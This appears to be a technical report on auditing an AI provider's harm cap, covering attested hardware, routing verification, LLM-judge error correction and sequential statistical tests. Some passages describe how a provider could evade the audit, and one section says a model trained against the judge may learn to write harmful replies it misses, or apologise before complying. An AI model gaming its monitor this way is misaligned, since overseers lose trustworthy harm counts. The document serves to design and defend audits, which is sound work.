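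Guo and colleagues' assumptions fit a provider trying to save money better than one trying to keep a certificate. They assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, can't recognise the auditor and won't spend extra computing power to disguise a substitute. But a provider would break the harm cap by moving only 4.2% of conversations from the strict version to the lenient one. If the method caught 42% of the misrouted replies, about 170 checks would give a 95% chance of catching one. The detection rate could be lower, because two versions of the same model probably resemble each other more than a large and a small model do. If the method caught only 1.3% of misrouted replies, the auditor would need about 5,500 checks for the same chance.

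The prototype runs its proofs in a protected area of an Intel processor, so its guarantees depend partly on that hardware. The abstract, however, describes the framework as working without trusted hardware.

### Hardware that signs what it runs

In a trusted execution environment, a processor isolates a program and encrypts its memory so that the machine's operator can't read or change either. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this protection now extends to Nvidia's GPUs and the links between them.

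*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) explains remote attestation, which the auditor uses to find out what such a machine is running. The auditor sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs it together with a hash of the software and configuration it loaded at launch. The auditor then checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the hash matches an approved version, and that the random number is the one just sent, which rules out an old report.

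The signature is evidence that a genuine chip started the approved software. It doesn't show that this software produced a particular log entry, because the provider may also have machines without protection. Bicakci's system for grant applications solves this problem by having the protected program sign each evaluation together with hashes of the application, the model and the scoring rules. An AI provider's protected program could likewise sign each reply together with the request's hash, the conversation's identifier and the model version. If the user's device or the gateway checks the signature when the reply arrives, the check also confirms that the user received the logged reply.

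The slowdown is moderate. Guo and colleagues cite about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chip, while *πCreds* (2026) finds that many language-model workloads slow down only slightly.

Attestation fails if someone steals the chip's signing key, because the thief can then sign a report for any software. In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets by placing a device between a computer's memory and its socket. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the chips' memory encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, Intel, AMD and Nvidia all offer these protections in server hardware and promise that they hold even against an attacker who fully controls the software. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans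 for a fix, because the company doesn't claim to protect against physical attacks.

*TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centres resist such attacks better. The guarding helps protect a customer from intruders, but it doesn't protect an auditor if the provider under audit owns the data centre. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that users must trust the cloud company, as well as the chipmaker, to secure the hardware physically. For an audit, the machines should therefore belong to a cloud company with no stake in the certificate.

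Some attacks don't require physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that in April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that lets a malicious host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports, and that it worked every time. Patches can fix some flaws. SecurityWeek reports that AMD had offered patches since July 2025 for StackWarp, a flaw it rated low in severity, which became public in January 2026. An auditor should insist on current patches and, even with those installed, re-run some entries.

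### Testing the service from outside

An auditor without weights or attestation can still question the service as an ordinary customer would. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* repeatedly asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, so its answer frequencies form a fingerprint. The auditor asks five questions 50 times each and compares the frequencies with those from a trusted copy of the claimed model. For the four models in the paper's cost analysis, these 250 requests cost less than five cents in total and gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time when the service used only the claimed model or only a substitute.

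A provider that substitutes another model for only some replies is harder to catch. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) has a separate test for this, which counts individual replies that appear to come from another model instead of averaging over all replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) also counts unusual replies, after adjusting for temperature. When a tenth of 200 replies came from a substitute, its test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, the test never detected it in simulated audits, and did so only 7% of the time when a quarter of the replies came from the earlier release. This failure matters for auditing harm caps because a provider's strict and lenient versions may be just as similar.

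Legitimate configuration changes can also set off an alarm. *CertClaim* (2026) criticises earlier tests for comparing a service with the claimed model in only one configuration, so that a new system prompt can look like a different model. *API-TAIL* allows for 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services that appeared to be running the claimed model. However, it requires a local copy of that model.

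Finding a trusted reference is harder. Tests of resellers compare their replies with those from the developer's own service, but here the developer may be the provider under audit. The auditor could record a fingerprint from an attested copy of each version before October and check for changes later. This fails if the provider recognises the test questions.

These tests are also too imprecise to detect small changes in routing weights. Even if a question always revealed which of two versions had answered, the estimated strict share would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points with 250 answers and a true share of two thirds. The auditor could easily miss the 4.2-point fall that brings the example mixture to its cap.

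### Routing that anyone can recompute

Re-running an entry shows which version produced a reply, but not whether the provider chose that version at random. The provider can make the choice checkable by calculating it from public data. For example, it can hash a public random value together with the conversation's identifier and convert the result into a number between 0 and 1. The conversation goes to the strict version if the number is below two thirds and to the lenient version otherwise. Anyone with the identifier can repeat the calculation.

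Users could do the calculation before they start a conversation. If they can influence the identifier, those looking for harmful replies could try different identifiers until one leads to the lenient version, which would take three attempts on average.

A verifiable random function prevents this by adding a secret key. The provider publishes a matching public key before October. For each input, the function has only one valid output, which nobody can predict without the secret key. The provider can attach to each output a short proof that anyone can check with the public key. Users therefore can't choose their version in advance, and the auditor can later confirm every assignment.

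The provider can still predict the outputs, so it must not choose the identifiers. If it did, it could read a request and then try identifiers until one assigned the request to the version it preferred. It could send every jailbreak to the lenient version and enough ordinary requests to the strict one to keep the overall share at two thirds. In the jailbreak example above, this would raise the harm rate from 0.47% to 0.73%, and every assignment would still pass the auditor's check.

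Numbering conversations in order leaves the provider less choice, but the provider could still decide which of several waiting requests gets the next number. A better identifier includes a random number that the user's device generates before the provider sees the request, so that the provider can't choose the input and the output remains unpredictable to the user. This protection fails if the provider rigs how its own app picks the number, so the auditor should test the app or use independent software.

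A provider could also abort conversations whose assignment it dislikes and wait for users to try again with new identifiers. To lower the strict version's share of completed conversations from 66.7% to 62.5%, it would have to abort one in six of the conversations assigned to that version, or 11% of all conversations. The log should therefore include failed attempts. The declaration should also cover legitimate exceptions, such as sending requests to a named fallback version during an overload, and limit how often they may occur.

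### Checking weights instead of counting harms

In Teh and Goldberg's example, the mixture reaches the 0.5% cap when the strict version's share of risky requests falls from two thirds to 62.5%.

Suppose the auditor knows which version answered each of 10,000 randomly chosen risky requests. If the true share is two thirds, the standard error of the estimate is √(⅔ × ⅓ / 10,000), or 0.47 percentage points. The cap is 4.17 points away, almost nine standard errors. If the auditor instead counts harmful replies in the same 10,000 entries, the distance is only half a standard error.

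| | Share sent to the strict version | Rate of harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| As declared | 66.7% | 0.467% |
| At the cap | 62.5% | 0.500% |
| Difference | 4.17 points | 0.033 points |
| Standard error with 10,000 entries | 0.47 points | 0.068 points |
| Difference in standard errors | 8.8 | 0.5 |
| Entries needed to tell them apart | about 1,400 | about 468,000 |

The last row allows a 5% chance of error in each direction. Counting harms would take more than four times as many risky requests as the service receives in October. Each reply would also need a judge to decide whether it was harmful, whereas a computer can identify which version produced it. Re-running 1,400 replies of 500 tokens each would cost a few dollars.

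The auditor can detect false version labels with even fewer checks. To lower the strict version's true share to 62.5% while the log still shows two thirds, the provider has to mislabel one in 16 of the replies it credits to that version. Re-running 47 of those replies gives a 95% chance of including at least one false label. In practice, the auditor will need more, because both versions may answer a dangerous request with the same short refusal, and the auditor then can't tell which version wrote it. If the auditor can recompute the routing, one confirmed mismatch outside the declared exceptions also disproves the provider's claim that it followed its routing rule.

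### What correct weights leave open

Correct weights keep the service within its harm cap only if each version's harm rate is known and stays the same. In the example, the service would reach the cap even with exactly the declared weights if the lenient version's true rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, or if the strict version's were 0.25% instead of 0.2%.

To measure the rates precisely enough to distinguish 1% from 1.1%, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, the auditor needs about 112,000 labelled replies from the lenient version alone. Checking weights therefore saves money only if the auditor can reuse those measurements for many months. A new version, a changed system prompt or a different safety filter requires new measurements.

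The rates also depend on who is using the service. If jailbreaks rose by the small amount described earlier, the provider would exceed the cap even if both versions stayed the same, every label was correct, and exactly two thirds of risky requests went to the strict version.

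## Deciding which logged replies were harmful

A log entry records what the system wrote or did, but not whether it was harmful. Somebody has to decide that by comparing the entry with the declared harm policy. Spending two minutes on each of October's 100,000 risky exchanges would take people more than 3,300 hours, so auditors will want a language model to do most of the reviewing. The model will make mistakes, and when harm is rare, a few mistakes can determine whether the provider gets its certificate.

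### From flagged replies to harmful ones

Two rates describe a judge's mistakes. The sensitivity *s* is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate *f* is the share of harmless replies that it flags. If the true harm rate is *r*, the flagged rate is

*p* = *sr* + *f*(1 − *r*).

Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*p* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

Rogan and Gladen worked out this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which shows that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

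Suppose the auditor's judge has a sensitivity of 90%, and the auditor assumes its false-positive rate is 1% when it is really 0.9%. The system gives harmful replies to 600 of 100,000 risky requests, or 0.6%, which is over the 0.5% cap. The judge flags 540 of the harmful replies and about 895 of the 99,400 harmless ones, for a flagged rate of 1.435%. The corrected rate is (1.435% − 1%)/(0.9 − 0.01), or about 0.49%, so the system passes.

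An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate was enough, because almost all the replies are harmless. The judge's sensitivity matters much less. If the false-positive rate really were 1% but the judge caught only 80% of harmful replies instead of the assumed 90%, the corrected rate would be 0.53%, still over the cap. The auditor would need human labels on about 100,000 harmless replies, roughly every risky exchange in October, to tell a false-positive rate of 0.9% from one of 1% with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

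A small calibration set can make the corrected estimate too imprecise to be much use. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

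The formula can return a negative rate. With an assumed false-positive rate of 1%, it does so in any month with fewer than 1,000 flags. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero, which for its classifier applies to any flagged rate below 3.2%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates for one dataset were negative because the judge's specificity, which is 1 − *f*, was estimated from three labels.

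### Why published error rates don't carry over

Recent experiments suggest that an auditor can't take both of the judge's error rates from an earlier test, because the rates change too much with the subject and with the model that wrote the replies.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models judge about 350 requests with replies. The judges were fairly consistent about violence and similar overt harms, but not about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. In this second group, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only judge to call most replies unsafe. The judges also disagreed about the requests themselves. Gemma rated 13% of the English requests in this group as safe, and Llama rated 81%. If a judge also decides which requests count as risky, this disagreement affects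 both the numerator and the denominator of the harm rate.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured *s* − *f*, the denominator of the correction, for judges that marked exam answers right or wrong. For one judge on biology questions, *s* − *f* was 0.38 on answers from a Qwen model but 0.09 on answers from a Gemma model. When Fiedler used one model's calibration for both, the corrected comparison in one subject ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. An auditor who wants separate harm rates for the strict and lenient versions therefore needs human labels from each. The overall rate doesn't require separate samples, because a random sample of the deployed mixture contains both versions in the right proportions.

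Attacks make judging harder still. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges with human labels on thousands of replies to harmful requests, many of them produced by jailbreaks. The judges did little better than chance. Another judge had already flagged all these replies, so they are unusually hard cases and don't show the error rate for a whole log. The results do suggest that a panel of judges can't replace people, because on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

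A judge can also detect a problem that its scoring form has no category for. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, its automatic pass-or-fail check flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a later set of 220, the language model that produced the quality scores wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 conversations. Its form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about faulty carts and order confirmations under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check also didn't use those scores. When a check flags nothing, the Rogan-Gladen correction can't estimate how many harmful replies the check missed. Before October, the auditor should plant known harmful replies of every declared kind and confirm that each one reaches the final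 count.

### Carrying the judge's uncertainty into the decision

The auditor can re-estimate the judge's error rates from fresh human labels and allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimate *s* and *f* from a small set of human labels, convert the cap into a flagged rate, and subtract a margin that is larger when there are fewer labels. With *s* = 90% and *f* = 1%, the 0.5% cap becomes a flagged rate of 1.445%. With 2,000 human labels, about ten of them harmful, the margin is 0.38 percentage points, so the judge may flag at most 1.07% of replies.

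A system would need a true harm rate of about 0.075% to pass this test half the time. A system with a rate of 0.23% would pass half the time if the same 2,000 labels were used without a judge, under the October rule of at most four harmful replies. So the judge makes certification harder here. By Feng and colleagues' condition, a judge with 90% sensitivity helps at a true harm rate of 0.3% only if its false-positive rate is below about 0.17%. Their synthetic tests used a cap of 25%, where false positives matter far less, and they warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare.

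*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead assumes limits on the judge's error rates. If the auditor knew only that the false-positive rate was between 0.8% and 1.2%, the flagged rate of 1.435% would be consistent with a harm rate anywhere from 0.26% to 0.71%. That range doesn't settle whether the system met the cap.

The auditor should also be wary of a perfect score on a few labels. A judge that catches all 12 harmful replies in a calibration set could still have a true sensitivity as low as 78%. When *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) included this kind of uncertainty in its corrected rates, the range for one comparison became too wide to support a headline result.

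### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines judge labels on everything with human labels on a random subsample. It doesn't require the auditor to know the judge's error rates. For October it would work like this:

1. The judge labels all 100,000 risky exchanges and flags 1,435 of them, or 1.435%.
2. The auditor draws 2,000 of the exchanges at random, and people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts.
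3. Suppose the people find 12 harmful replies and the judge flagged 29 replies in the same subsample. The judge has overcounted by 17 in 2,000, or 0.85 percentage points.
4. The auditor subtracts the overcount from the flagged rate and gets 0.585%.

On average this gives the right answer for any judge, however bad, because the subsample measures the judge's net error on this very log. A poor judge makes the estimate noisier, though. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge's labels a weight *λ*:

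estimate = human rate in the subsample + *λ* × (flagged rate in the log − flagged rate in the subsample).

With *λ* = 1 this is the plain method, and with *λ* = 0 it does not use the judge. The best weight in the example is about 0.37, which gives 0.594%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues derive formulas for each method's precision in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). The table applies these formulas to the October log, with a true harm rate of 0.6%, a sensitivity of 90% and 2,000 human labels.

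| Method | Standard error if *f* = 0.9% | Standard error if *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.17 points | 0.17 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.25 points | 0.10 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 0.22 points | 0.09 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.14 points | 0.09 points |

With the worse judge, two of the three methods do worse than using the human labels alone, while PPI++ makes 2,000 human labels as informative as about 3,000. With the better judge, the same 2,000 labels are as informative as nearly 8,000, so an auditor gains more from reducing the judge's false positives than from using a better formula.

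The method also needs enough human labels. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), it kept false findings at the intended rate in about 3.68 million simulated trials, but the paper cites evidence that the method performs poorly with very few labels. Its software requires at least 15. At a harm rate of 0.6%, a sample of 15 replies would contain no harmful ones 91% of the time, so checking a harm cap requires far more labels.

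### Labelling where harm is likely

In a random subsample, nearly all the replies that humans label are harmless. In stratified sampling, the auditor uses the judge's flags to divide the log into groups and samples each group at its own rate.

For example, a system might have a true harm rate of 0.3%, and the auditor might be able to get human labels for 5,000 replies. The judge, with *s* = 90% and *f* = 0.9%, flags 270 harmful and 897 harmless replies. People label all 1,167, which gives an exact count of the harmful ones, equal to 0.27% of the 100,000 risky requests. They use the other 3,833 labels on a random sample of the 98,833 unflagged replies, which include the 30 harmful ones that the judge missed. If the sample contains three of those, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 0.20% of unflagged replies are harmful. The total harm rate is then at most 0.47%, and the system passes.

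The chance of finding three or fewer is about 97%. With 5,000 labels spread at random over the whole log, the same system would pass only about 66% of the time. A worse judge makes the system less likely to pass but does not affect the 5% limit on false certificates. For example, if the judge caught only half of the harmful replies, the pass rate under stratified sampling would fall to about 74%. The bound applies to a single analysis of a closed log, and repeated analyses of a growing log need wider bounds.

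The auditor can also base each entry's chance of selection on the judge's score, then weight each selected entry by the inverse of that chance. A harmful entry with a 1 in 100 chance of selection then counts as 100 entries. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes how Pinterest combines this kind of sampling with labels from a language model to produce daily estimates with confidence ranges. Every entry must have some chance of selection, or the auditor will miss harmful entries that the judge scored as almost certainly harmless.

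Even good sampling can't measure the rarest harms precisely. Meta, for example, publishes estimates of how often people view content that breaks its rules, but it gives only an upper limit for violations that people seldom see.

### Estimating harms too rare to appear in the sample

For catastrophic replies, the auditor can study the model directly. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, may show that the model can produce such a reply. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure doesn't establish how likely such failures are.

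In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions up to 10,000 times each, without jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always produced its most likely words, but it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 random tries. To estimate such small probabilities with fewer tries, they used importance sampling, which involved altering the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful replies more often. They then sampled from this unsafe version and weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to give it.

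Suppose 25 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and that version was 500 times more likely than the real model to produce each of them. Each harmful reply then counts as 1/500 of a reply, so the real model's estimated rate of harmful replies is 25/500 × 1/500, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Their method needs the model's weights and relies on a judge to recognise harm. It also measures the risk of particular requests, and a small rewording can change that risk enormously. Rewording one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The auditor therefore has to test many phrasings, preferably drawn from real traffic. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in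 Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, so it doesn't need an unsafe version. The method repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished replies that seem likely to turn harmful.

### When human labellers disagree

All these corrections rely on human labels being correct, but people make mistakes too. Suppose each labeller catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly marks 1% of harmless ones. At a true rate of 0.3%, one labeller per reply would produce a measured rate of about 1.27%, more than twice the cap. Taking the majority of three labellers lowers it to 0.32% if their mistakes are independent. The mistakes won't be independent if all three labellers misread the policy in the same way or can see the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* lists the display of that verdict on its labelling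 form as a source of bias.

Labellers sometimes disagree even when none of them has made a mistake. When psychiatrists and psychologists rated ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, OpenAI found that they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Because of such disagreement, the declaration has to define a harmful reply by a voting rule. Suppose that in the October sample of 2,000, all three labellers call three replies harmful, exactly two call another four harmful, and only one calls another nine harmful. The count is 3 if the vote must be unanimous, 7 if a majority is enough, and 16 if a single vote is enough. Under the October decision rule, those counts would make the claim supported, undecidable and contradicted, respectively.

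Labellers also need to know whether to judge a reply by the model's willingness to help with something harmful or by the reply's effect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply with a harmful request, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked. That is a sensible measure of a model's behaviour, but a regulator concerned about injuries might not count instructions that don't work.

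### Harm that one entry doesn't show

One customer in Zhang and colleagues' tests asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. To catch a mistake there, a judge needs the whole conversation and a record of the agent's actions.

Judging whether a reply was harmful sometimes requires more than the conversation it appeared in. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes risks that emerge across separate conversations, such as when subtle signs of harmful intent in one are followed in a later one by a request that looks harmless by itself. ChatGPT now keeps short, temporary notes on such signs for serious safety concerns. In tests spanning several conversations, the updates to ChatGPT improved safe responses by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.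 If the model had such notes when it replied, the log should include them, or the judge will have less information than the model had.

The log never shows what the user did next, such as whether they followed dangerous medical advice or ignored it. A cap that an auditor can check from the log therefore has to limit harmful replies rather than injuries. Hospital reports, complaints and lawsuits can reveal kinds of harm that the policy missed, but they arrive late, and auditors can't calculate a monthly rate from them.

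The user's intent is also hidden. An explanation of how to open a lock may help a locked-out tenant or a burglar. The declaration can define harm by what the conversation reveals, so that the explanation counts as harmful if the user has mentioned breaking into a neighbour's flat. This rule undercounts harmful replies to users who hide their purpose. For information that could enable mass casualties, the policy should ignore intent and count any reply that provides it as harmful.

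### When the provider games the judge

A provider that supplies both the judge and its error rates can pass the audit without altering the log. If it trains the model by rewarding replies that the judge doesn't flag, the model may learn to write harmful replies that the judge misses. Suppose this lowers the judge's sensitivity from 90% to 50%, but the auditor still uses 90%. If the reported false-positive rate of 1% is correct, the auditor will estimate a harm rate of 0.44% when the true rate is 0.8%.

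An audit can undercount harmful replies without any bad intent. If the provider already filters replies with the auditor's judge, running that judge again on the delivered replies will flag almost nothing, however many of them are harmful. The auditor therefore has to use a different judge from the provider's filter.

Judges are easy to mislead. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which adding an apology to the start of a reply shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A provider could exploit this by training its model to apologise before it complies. The paper also cites experiments by Li and colleagues in which optimised attacks made judges classify every harmful output as safe.

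Fresh human labels are the best protection against the judge's errors. In prediction-powered inference and in the stratified test, people label random entries from the same log, so harm that the judge misses still enters the estimate. The provider must not learn which entries people will label until it has committed to the log, and it must not choose or pay the labellers.

A provider can also settle its definitions after seeing the results. *A Coin Flip for Safety* rates replies from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance, and counts everything from 3, partial compliance, as harmful. If a sample of 2,000 contained nine replies at level 3, two at level 4 and one at level 5, moving the line from 3 to 4 would cut the count from 12 to 3 and turn an undecidable claim into a supported one. Trying several judges and reporting the most favourable result has a similar effect. Feng and colleagues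 recommend choosing the judge on separate data or tightening the test to account for the number of judges tried. With ten judges, an allowed error probability of 5% becomes 0.5% for each.

The auditor should therefore fix the judge before the period starts by publishing a commitment to the judge's model, instructions and flagging threshold. The provider needs to see the harm policy and some worked examples in order to follow the policy, but it doesn't need to query the judge. If the auditor holds the judge, the provider can't test replies against it in advance. But the auditor must then run the judge on conversations the auditor may not be allowed to read, which requires further safeguards.

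Each month's verdicts reveal something about what a secret judge misses, and new model versions may write in ways that it judges less accurately. The auditor should therefore replace the judge regularly, but only between periods. The auditor should also run the old and new judges on the same entries to see how much of any change in the flagged rate comes from the switch. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a reference set, labelled by subject experts, that Pinterest uses to compare judges and manage policy changes. OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones because its tools change. If the policy changes, people should label the same sample under both versions.

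A provider that can appeal will contest only the replies that labellers called harmful, so even honest corrections will all push the measured harm rate down. One-sided review can change a count a great deal. In another batch, Zhang and colleagues' reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and 85 survived a second check that tried to refute each one. If appeals are allowed, the reviewers should also recheck a random set of replies labelled harmless, without knowing which replies the provider has contested.

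## Statistical certificates that stay valid while the log grows

Under the October rule, the auditor labels 2,000 entries, counts the harmful ones and stops. If the count is between 5 and 15, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor would naturally want to draw more entries and look again. An auditor who follows a service all year will also want to check every week and issue a certificate as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary 5% test doesn't allow these repeated looks, because its error probability applies to a single look at a sample whose size was fixed in advance. Anytime-valid tests do, because their error probability holds no matter when or how often the auditor looks. The calculations below assume that the judge's labels are correct.

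### Why repeated checking breaks an ordinary test

With a cap of 0.5%, the auditor can certify after 598 entries if none is harmful, after 947 if one is, or after 1,258 if two are. Each of these rules is a valid 5% test by itself. But suppose the auditor starts with 598 entries, extends the sample to 947 if one is harmful, and extends it to 1,258 if a second is. A system exactly at the cap then has three chances to pass. The first look gives it a 5.0% chance of passing, the second adds 2.6 percentage points, and the third adds 1.8, for a total of 9.4%.

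Checking the log more often raises the chance of wrongly certifying a system. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) tests whether a model update changed decisions outside a region the developer declared in advance. Each decision either changed or didn't, so the same statistics apply as for a harm label. In the paper's simulation, the limit was 2% and the auditor reapplied an exact 5% rule after every five entries. The rule wrongly certified 33% of the systems that were exactly at the limit.

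An auditor can correct an ordinary test by dividing the 5% among all the planned looks, but this wastes evidence. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compared such a correction with a bound built on the betting method described next. The betting bound was tighter at every sample size they tried, and they could look at any time.

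### Evidence as winnings from a bet

The auditor starts with one unit of play money and bets on each labelled entry before seeing its label. The odds are fair for a system exactly at the cap. If the cap is 0.5%, such a system gives one harmful reply in 200, so a bet that the next reply is harmless risks 199 times what it can win. On average, the auditor's money stays the same if the system is at the cap and shrinks if it is over. The auditor can therefore expect to make money only if the system is under the cap.

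Ville's inequality (1939) limits this test's probability of error. If an auditor starts with one unit of money and stops on reaching 20, the average amount the auditor ends with can't be more than one unit when the system is at or over the cap. If the probability of reaching 20 were more than 5%, that average would be more than 20 × 0.05 = 1. So the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, no matter how many entries the auditor labels or how often the auditor checks the results.

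If the auditor expects a harm rate *p* below the cap *c*, the best stake is a share 1 − *p*/*c* of the current money. With *c* = 0.5% and *p* = 0.2%, that is 60%. A harmless reply then increases the money by 0.3%, and a harmful one removes 60% of it. In general, a harmless entry multiplies the money by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*) and a harmful one multiplies it by *p*/*c*. Each factor is the label's probability at rate *p* divided by its probability at the cap, so the auditor's money is a likelihood ratio. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that a bet of this size exactly reproduces Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s.

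It is easier to add than to multiply, so the auditor can keep a running score in natural logarithms, written ln:

- each harmless entry adds ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*));
- each harmful entry subtracts ln(*c*/*p*);
- the auditor certifies when the score reaches ln 20, or about 3.0.

With the same *c* and *p*, a harmless entry adds 0.00301 to the natural logarithm of the money and a harmful one subtracts 0.916, so it takes about 304 harmless entries to offset one harmful entry. For example, 500 harmless entries raise the money from 1 to 4.51. A harmful entry then cuts it to 1.80, and another 800 harmless entries raise it to 20.03, so the auditor can certify after 1,301 entries.

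### How many entries it takes

The average number of entries needed is ln 20 divided by the average gain per entry. The table shows the results for a cap of 0.5%, assuming the auditor has guessed the system's true rate correctly.

| True harm rate | A harmless entry adds | A harmful entry subtracts | Average entries to certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00401 | 1.609 | 1,250 |
| 0.2% (all strict) | 0.00301 | 0.916 | 2,600 |
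| 0.3% | 0.00201 | 0.511 | 6,400 |
| 0.4% | 0.00100 | 0.223 | 28,000 |
| 0.467% (two thirds strict) | 0.00033 | 0.069 | 260,000 |

The provider that runs only the strict version can get its certificate after a few days of labelling. The one that runs the two-thirds mixture needs a hundred times as many entries, and the example service receives only 100,000 risky requests a month. A provider can therefore reduce the labelling it needs by staying well below its cap.

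A better test wouldn't help much. Usama and Qadir give a lower limit on the average number of entries needed by any test whose error probability stays within its limit when the log is checked continuously. To certify the system 95% of the time with at most a 5% chance of a false certificate, such a test needs an average of at least 2,260 entries for the strict system and about 232,000 for the mixture.

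Checking continuously can even reduce the number of labels needed. A fixed sample that passes the strict system 95% of the time needs about 4,100 entries, because it has to be large enough to allow for unlucky draws. The betting test stops early when the evidence is clear, although some runs take more than twice the average number of entries. For the mixture, the betting test needs 260,000 entries on average, compared with 468,000 for the fixed sample calculated earlier.

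The auditor can run a second bet against the provider's claim that the rate is at or below the cap. If that bet reaches 20, the auditor can reject the claim. For a system with a harm rate of 1%, twice the cap, this would take roughly 1,700 entries on average. Until one of the bets reaches 20, the claim remains undecided and the auditor can label more entries.

### Choosing the bet

A poor guess at the harm rate delays certification but doesn't raise the chance of a false certificate. In one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments, the average time to certify ranged from 14.6 trials with a well-chosen stake to 403.9 with one that was far too small. The rate of false certificates was at most 4.71% across the stakes they tried, below the 5% limit.

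Guessing too low is riskier for the provider than guessing too high. If the auditor bets on 0.467% and the true rate is 0.2%, the certificate takes about 15,300 entries instead of 2,600. If the auditor bets on 0.2% and the true rate is 0.467%, the score falls on average and will probably never reach the threshold. The same happens with a bet on 0.2% at any true rate above 0.33%, even though the cap is 0.5%.

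The auditor could therefore let the provider name the expected rate. The provider gets its certificate soonest by being honest, because exaggerating its safety makes the certificate harder to get. Election auditors already use reported results in this way. *RiLACS* sets the stakes from the reported vote totals and finishes significantly earlier than older methods that inspect ballots one at a time.

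When nobody has a good guess at the harm rate, the auditor can divide the starting money among several bets and certify when their total reaches 20. Usama and Qadir put half on a rate of zero and divide the rest equally among nine rates, from a tenth to nine tenths of the limit. Each of those nine bets starts with 1/18 of the money, so the total reaches 20 by the time any one of them has grown 360-fold. On average, splitting the money this way takes less than twice as many log entries as betting everything on the best of the nine.

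### Confidence sequences

A likelihood-ratio certificate tests only whether the rate is under a particular cap. An auditor may also want a range of plausible rates that stays valid as the data accumulate. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at one chosen moment. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) defines a 95% confidence sequence as a series of ranges with at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value.

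To build a range of plausible harm rates, the auditor runs a separate betting test against every possible rate and keeps the rates whose tests haven't reached 20. The range excludes the true rate only if the test against it reaches 20, which happens with probability at most 5%. The auditor can stop at any time, report the current range, and compare it with a cap proposed after labelling began.

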